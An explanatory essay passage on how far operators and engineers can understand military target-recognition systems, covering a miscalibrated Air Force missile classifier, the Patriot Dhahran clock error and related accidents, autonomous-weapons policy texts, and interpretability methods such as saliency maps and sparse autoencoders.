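In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.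 Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

An operator who relied on the program's estimate of its own accuracy would have expected 90 of every 100 labels to be right, but only 25 would have been. The Canadian experiments suggested that displaying a system's reliability can help people, but displaying this estimate would have made operators' judgement worse, because it barely reflected the change that had sharply reduced the program's accuracy.

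The test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it doesn't show which change caused the failure. It also doesn't show what operators knew, since Defense One doesn't report that any took part. The people who discovered the weakness had a second sensor and knew the right answers. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which makes the experiment sound like a failure in service.

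The developers could have given an operator one useful warning beforehand, that the program had learned only from oblique views. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recommend more generally that developers test a system in different conditions and tell users where it does well and badly. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for example, may not work on pictures of Germany or Russia. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see for themselves that performance has dropped.

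Like a written rule, a list of tested conditions helps an operator decide when to doubt a label. But the list covers only the differences that the developers thought of. They may record the angle, the season and the country, and overlook that every missile in the training pictures stood on the same kind of truck. A reader of the invented missile rule can be sure that no such hidden detail affects the label.

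### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that some already use computer vision to recognise targets. She cites *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, her 2023 study with Tom Watts of how autonomy in these weapons affects human control. Operators usually approve the attack, according to Bode, but reports from Ukraine describe munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

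Ukrainian manufacturers give a different account. Every company that spoke to Military Times said it always left the final decision to a human operator. They have an interest in saying so, but both accounts could be true. An operator may choose a vehicle on the screen and then lose the radio link to jamming, so that the software follows the vehicle on its own for the last few hundred metres. The manufacturer could call this a human decision even though nobody could correct an error after the link failed.

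In that case, the operator has to judge in advance whether the recogniser will keep tracking the right vehicle if, say, a civilian lorry passes in front of it. Neither Bode nor the manufacturers describe what operators learn about such failures, or who teaches them.

### What official texts require operators to understand

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it classifies targets, so it covers Patriot in automatic mode. The directive calls for training that enables operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.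 It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a Political Declaration on military AI. It states, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people who use or approve such systems should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The Red Cross had gone further in 2021, asking states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with those that target people directly.

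UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under a draft text from May 2025, states were to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The expert group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend a legal form.

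Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

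All these texts date from after the 2003 Patriot accidents, so the Army did not violate any of them at the time. The table shows how they would apply to Patriot as crews operated it in 2003.

| Text | Requirement | Would Patriot in 2003 have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Training in the system's limits in realistic conditions | No, because courses left out false alarms |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Controls that trained operators readily understand | Doubtful, because "ready" could start a launch |
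| Political Declaration | Enough understanding to judge in context | No, because crews trained for generic threats |
| Red Cross (2021) | Effects that people can understand, predict and explain | It depends on whose understanding counts |
| UN draft (May 2025) | Measures against automation bias | No, because crews learned to trust the system |

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which follows Hawley here, the Army began keeping launchers in standby after the Tornado accident, so that someone again had to act deliberately before the system could fire. The safeguard failed in the F/A-18 case because the officer who ordered "ready" either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do.

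A defender of the Army could answer that its crews were qualified and that none of these requirements sets a pass mark. "Sufficiently understand" could mean completing a course or scoring well on a test that includes misleading tracks. The Patriot crews would have met the first standard. Without a required test, an army can say it complies with most of these texts regardless of what its operators know.

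The training requirements do not include knowing a classifier's rule. A crew whose weapon uses a neural network could meet them if the developers had tested the network widely and taught the crew where it failed. On Probasco's evidence, the soldiers who switched off Maven's algorithms came closer to meeting these requirements than the Patriot crews who worked with hand-written rules.

Extra time would not be a substitute. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably had longer than that, even by Hawley's estimate. The group's other proposal deals more directly with what the crew lacked. It would require the Pentagon to obtain a standard document listing the system's training data and known failures before awarding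 a contract.

The Red Cross's wording is ambiguous because it can refer to either the designers or the crew. If it is enough for engineers to explain a weapon's effects, Patriot probably meets the standard, and a large neural network may not. If the crew must be able to predict those effects, Patriot as the Army used it in 2003 fails as well. The experts drafting the UN instrument could remove the ambiguity by stating who must understand the weapon and when.

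## What designers and investigators can trace

Engineers can explain a written rule to a crew or an inquiry only if they understand it themselves. The best-documented test of whether Patriot's engineers understood their rules came after a battery failed at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The battery was in range of an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, but never fired, and the Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Outside investigators later read the code that caused the failure.

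### A clock error that grew by the hour

When Patriot's radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes echoes only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, finding the object inside the gate confirms that it is a Scud. The gate was therefore part of how Patriot classified missiles. At Dhahran, the gate was in the wrong place.

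The fault began with the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. A computer can't store 0.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, and Patriot's registers held only 24 binary digits. In Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), a computer scientist works out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The error in the time was therefore

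error in seconds = running time in seconds / 1,048,576.

| Hours since switch-on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The errors and distances come from GAO, and the percentages are extrapolated from its figure of 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent.

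But as Skeel noticed, rounding alone can't explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if it converts both times in the same inaccurate way, nearly all of the error disappears in the subtraction. If two pulses are sent 360,000 and 360,001 seconds after switch-on (about 100 hours), the software converts the times to 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567. The difference is still one second, with an error of less than a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres.

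The error mattered because programmers had partly corrected it. When they adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer could then subtract an earlier time that was inaccurate from a later time that was accurate. In the example, 360,001 minus 359,999.6567 gives 1.3433 seconds instead of 1, so the computer looks for the missile more than half a kilometre from where it is.

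An engineer could find the fault only by comparing every place where the program used the time. Checked separately, the old conversion had a harmless rounding error and the new routine was an improvement. Although people had written every line, this fault was harder to find than the descending jet in the invented missile rule.

Measurements revealed the problem before anyone found it in the code. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had refused to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, Israeli data showed the American project office that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software five days later. After the war, GAO's investigators read the tracking and engagement programs, examined the machine instructions that had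 caused the error, and checked the correction by repeating the key calculations.

Because the error grew in proportion to running time, one measurement was enough to calculate the shift after any number of hours. If the gate moves 20 per cent in eight hours, it moves 50 per cent in 20 hours. But Army officials did not use the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could run before it would lose a target. On 21 February, they sent users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming. The message did not specify a number of hours, because the officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

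A one-sentence warning to restart the system at least every eight hours would have been useful. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The crew needed a specific time limit, but no knowledge of binary numbers. Shutting down the radar when Scuds might be on their way was a risk, and the crew couldn't weigh 90 seconds without protection against a danger that began after an unspecified "very long" time.

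The crew could not have discovered the fault at the console either. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper on the accident, writes that the operators were expecting this Scud because a unit ahead of them had tracked it, but their screens showed no sign of it, so they had no label to question. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport, while Saǧlam adds that the software cassettes had arrived in Riyadh on 24 February without the highest delivery priority.

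### How well the makers knew their software

Patriot's engineers corrected the clock error within days of receiving the data, but it had surprised them. The original program was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual steps. According to Saǧlam, the code ran to more than a million lines, and in 1990 the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, assessed and installed a change for intercepting Scuds in less than a week. GAO counted six modifications during the conflict. Few people could have understood the whole program while it was changing that fast.

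Engineers also inherited decisions from older systems. Hawley reports a contractor's remark that Patriot's automatic logic came from the Safeguard anti-missile system, and says the Army included the automatic mode partly because it was available. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, a Bell Laboratories overview, mentions millions of lines of code in Safeguard and leaves out a few innovations because they were classified. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010), the system became operational only in September 1975. Patriot was already in development by then.

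It is unclear how much of the older system's logic Patriot's designers took over, but the remark suggests that engineers can read code and still not know what it assumes. Suppose a line in the older system makes it engage any object falling towards a defended city. There are no friendly aircraft at the edge of space, so the line's author doesn't write an exception for them. An engineer who moves the line to Patriot can read exactly what it does without seeing the assumption that made it safe. Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped how much the change of setting mattered.

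In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the way armed forces buy software keeps such mistakes hidden. He describes the "waterfall" model, in which officials and contractors settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators mostly get to comment during the late tests, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Designers therefore don't learn how crews will use the system, and crews receive software with faults that somebody may already know about.

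Aegis provides his clearest example. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss over it. RCA sent its specification to the Navy, which came back for one meeting of a few hours. The Vincennes later went to sea without this indicator, and its crew believed that a climbing airliner was descending. At least one designer had understood this weakness more than ten years before the accident.

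Patriot's false missile tracks are closer to a case of automation that its own designers couldn't understand. When several nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. Ding acknowledges that developers would have had difficulty discovering this in advance. An engineer could understand one radar's software perfectly and still not foresee what several radars would do together. Similarly, the Navy traced the IFF software fault only after the Gettysburg accident. But engineers could eventually explain both errors.

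Ding's evidence against the waterfall model is three accidents and one success with a different method. The success was flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which didn't choose targets. Its developers fixed an overload within 12 hours by working with its users. Ding also treats Dhahran as a failure of communication between contractors and users, which fits the Army's false assumption about running times. But Skeel's account suggests that quick changes can also introduce errors, since the half-installed routine was itself a modification for the war. Programmers in closer contact with users would have learned how long batteries ran, but they would still have had to check every place where the program used the clock.

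### Looking inside an image classifier

Suppose a neural network labels an infrared picture of a friendly jet as a missile, and the jet is shot down. Investigators can feed the picture back into the network and get the same label, but they won't find a condition that the jet met or a routine that somebody forgot to insert. They need indirect methods to explain the label.

Saliency maps are the oldest of these methods. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score for "missile" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the picture accordingly. A later method, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation for a deeper layer of the network and produces a coarser map. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a map that highlights a wing or fuselage. The map shows an engineer where the evidence is, but not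 whether the network responded to the aircraft's shape, its markings or something that tends to appear beside it.

A map can also be wrong about where the evidence is, so engineers test its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the network really does. In a deletion test, they remove the pixels the map marks as most important first and measure how fast the score falls. In an insertion test, they start with an empty or blurred picture and put those pixels back. Suppose a map highlights the jet's nose. If blurring the nose cuts the probability of "missile" from 0.9 to 0.3, while blurring a random patch of the same size cuts it only to 0.85, the map has identified something the network uses. If blurring either patch has the same effect, the map provides little information about what the network uses.

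Common methods don't always do well on such tests. *DeepFaith* (2025) compared explanation methods on 12 tasks using several measures of faithfulness. On three of the tasks, plain saliency maps had average ranks between 11.0 and 13.2 (lower is better). The paper's own method had an average rank of 3.4 on one task, though its developers have an interest in it comparing well. Even a perfectly faithful map would explain only one picture, and investigators would need to examine many more before they could tell a crew which other jets to worry about.

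Concept-based methods test whether ideas that people can name affect a network's output. In one such method, TCAV, an engineer might collect pictures with and without snow and find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. The engineer then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "missile". If it does, the network is treating snow as evidence of a missile, and the developers can warn crews about it. The engineer has to think of snow first, so the method won't reveal a pattern in the training pictures that nobody has noticed.

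A concept bottleneck builds the named ideas into the classifier. The network first estimates features that people have chosen, such as "has wings" or "has an exhaust plume", and a second step picks the label from those estimates. Engineers can inspect the second step almost like a written rule, and can correct a wrong estimate to see whether the label changes. But the first step still turns pixels into "has wings" in a way nobody can read. An operator would be in much the same position as the Aegis officers who write a rule about "hostile" tracks without controlling how a track is classified as hostile.

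### Searching for features nobody named

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's features without a list of concepts to start from. They address the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder is a second, smaller model that engineers train on the network's internal values. It learns to rewrite those values as a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and to rebuild the original values from that list. Engineers hope each entry will correspond to one thing a person can recognise.

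Sharma tried this on a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The network divides each picture into a grid of 49 squares and describes each square with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turned these numbers into 8,192 possible features and could rebuild the originals almost perfectly. Sharma ranked the features by how strongly they responded, then looked at the 50 image patches that most activated each of the top 100. People could easily name some of these features, including landing gear, the windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings.

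Other features responded to more than one thing. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but sometimes to the area around its engines. A label like "landing gear" would therefore describe most of what the feature did, but the exceptions could be the cases that lead to a wrong answer.

To test whether the features mattered to the classifier, Sharma chose eight that were easy to interpret. In one test, Sharma blurred the patch of the picture that activated the feature and compared the result with blurring a random patch. In the other, Sharma set the feature to zero inside the network and compared the result with removing a random feature. Sharma also ran the network's numbers through the autoencoder without removing anything, because reconstructing them can itself change the classifier's answer. Sharma concludes that such features are partly interpretable and relevant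 to the classifier, but that the evidence for a label is often spread across several features and places.

This was a student project on clear photographs, and the eight features were chosen partly because they looked meaningful. It is a good demonstration of what an engineer can learn, but it falls far short of explaining how the network recognises aircraft. If the network misidentified a jet, an investigator might find that the "landing gear" feature had contributed to the error. That would be a useful clue, but the investigator still wouldn't know which other pictures the network would misidentify.

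Researchers disagree about how much these features can be trusted. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable features in several types of vision model. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues are more doubtful. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they tested whether the usual quality measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the original values and how few features are active at once, indicate whether people can understand the features.

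For comparison, the researchers adapted a score from research on language models. A language model receives captions for parts of five pictures, along with how strongly each part activated a feature, and guesses what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that guess to predict the feature's response to ten other pictures, five of them random. The closer the predictions are to the real responses, the higher the score. This is a simulatability test for a single feature, and the researchers checked it in a study with human users. The usual measures did not agree with this score or with one another, so Sharma's nearly perfect rebuilding does not guarantee that the features mean what they appear to mean.

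One way to settle such disputes is to compare the features with pictures that people have already labeled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes a gap in this kind of testing for complex images. Chiaburu and colleagues also worked with simple data, in which a picture usually shows one bird or one everyday object. A drone's view of a battlefield contains many objects, some partly hidden or camouflaged.

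Recognising targets in radar images poses the same difficulty. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and engineers have written software to recognise targets in such images for about 50 years. Older programs compared a target with stored templates or physical models, whereas the most accurate recent ones use neural networks. According to *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), these networks still lack a comprehensive explanation in terms that suit radar. Some developers feed the network physically meaningful measurements, but people still cannot interpret what it does with them.

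The paper proposes breaking the network's internal features into components that correspond roughly to the parts of a target that reflect radar strongly. An engineer might then learn that a label depended on echoes from, say, a turret and a gun barrel. That would be much more useful to a crew than a coloured patch, if the components accurately represent what the network does and the crew can see the same reflections on its screen.

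### What designers can pass on to a crew

When a system is opaque to its designers, that limits what anyone can teach its operators. Patriot's engineers could have told the crew at Dhahran about the 20-hour limit, and could have told the crew that shot down the Tornado which friendly aircraft met the criteria. The engineers of a learned classifier can warn operators only about failures they have found by testing it or partly analysing its features.

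This difference matters when a crew meets conditions that nobody tested. Once engineers knew what caused the clock error, they could use a measurement at eight hours to calculate the shift after 20 or 100. If a network recognises 90 per cent of tanks on clear ground and 70 per cent under 5 centimetres of snow, nobody can calculate the percentage it will recognise under 10 centimetres. It might do slightly worse, or fail completely once snow covers the tanks' tracks, so the developers have to collect new pictures and test again.

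A test without errors also gives developers only limited assurance about a network. Suppose they show it 300 pictures of friendly jets descending towards an airfield, and it labels none of them "missile". If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The developers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent for pictures like those in the test. By contrast, an engineer who reads the invented missile rule can rule out the label for every jet that descends at less than 10 degrees, if the radar has measured the angle correctly.

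Repairs follow the same pattern. Once engineers knew about the missing calls to the clock routine, they could correct the calculation and check the result by hand. Developers usually repair a network by adding pictures of the kind it got wrong to the training data and training it again. As with Maven's updates, they then have to test for new errors and give crews a revised list of failures.

A list of this kind may still serve operators better than a rule that nobody has taught them. Hawley wants crews to learn through experience when they can trust a system and when it needs a closer look, and they can do that without reading any code. Suppose a written rule produces 1,000 "missile" labels, 50 of them wrong, and its crew doesn't know the criteria and accepts every label. A network also produces 1,000 labels, 80 of them wrong, but its developers have found that 60 of those errors fall among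 the 200 labels it gives in snow or from directly overhead. If the network's crew rechecks those 200 and catches two thirds of the errors among them, it accepts 40 wrong labels, 10 fewer than the first crew, even though the network is less accurate than the rule.

To do this, the crew must also take a second look at 140 correct labels, which may be impossible with a missile on its way. The list works only if the crew can recognise the conditions on it. Operators can see that it is snowing, but they could not use a warning about a mixed feature deep inside the network. The developers also have to send the list to the people at the consoles, and the Army failed to do that with what it had learned about Patriot from its own tests.

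Hawley writes that when those tests revealed misclassified tracks, Patriot's developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence. A better classifier may well have made fewer errors, but crews would still have needed to be told about the remaining ones. Hawley also writes that after 2003 the Army began teaching trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. A system using written rules could answer such a query with the measured values and the limits they had passed, while an image network could give a probability or a map, and the trainee would also need to know how far to trust it.

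But Hawley also says that operators often need deep knowledge of how a system works and how its algorithms determine its behaviour, so that they can step in when something unusual happens. A designer can provide that knowledge for a written rule, along with a list of its known failures, and a crew with both would probably do better than either crew in the example. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against failing to teach crews the rule than against using a written rule.

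It also leaves 20 wrong labels from the network that involved neither snow nor an overhead view. The crew has no reason to doubt these labels, and the developers can't warn the crew until someone thinks of the right condition to test or an enemy finds it.
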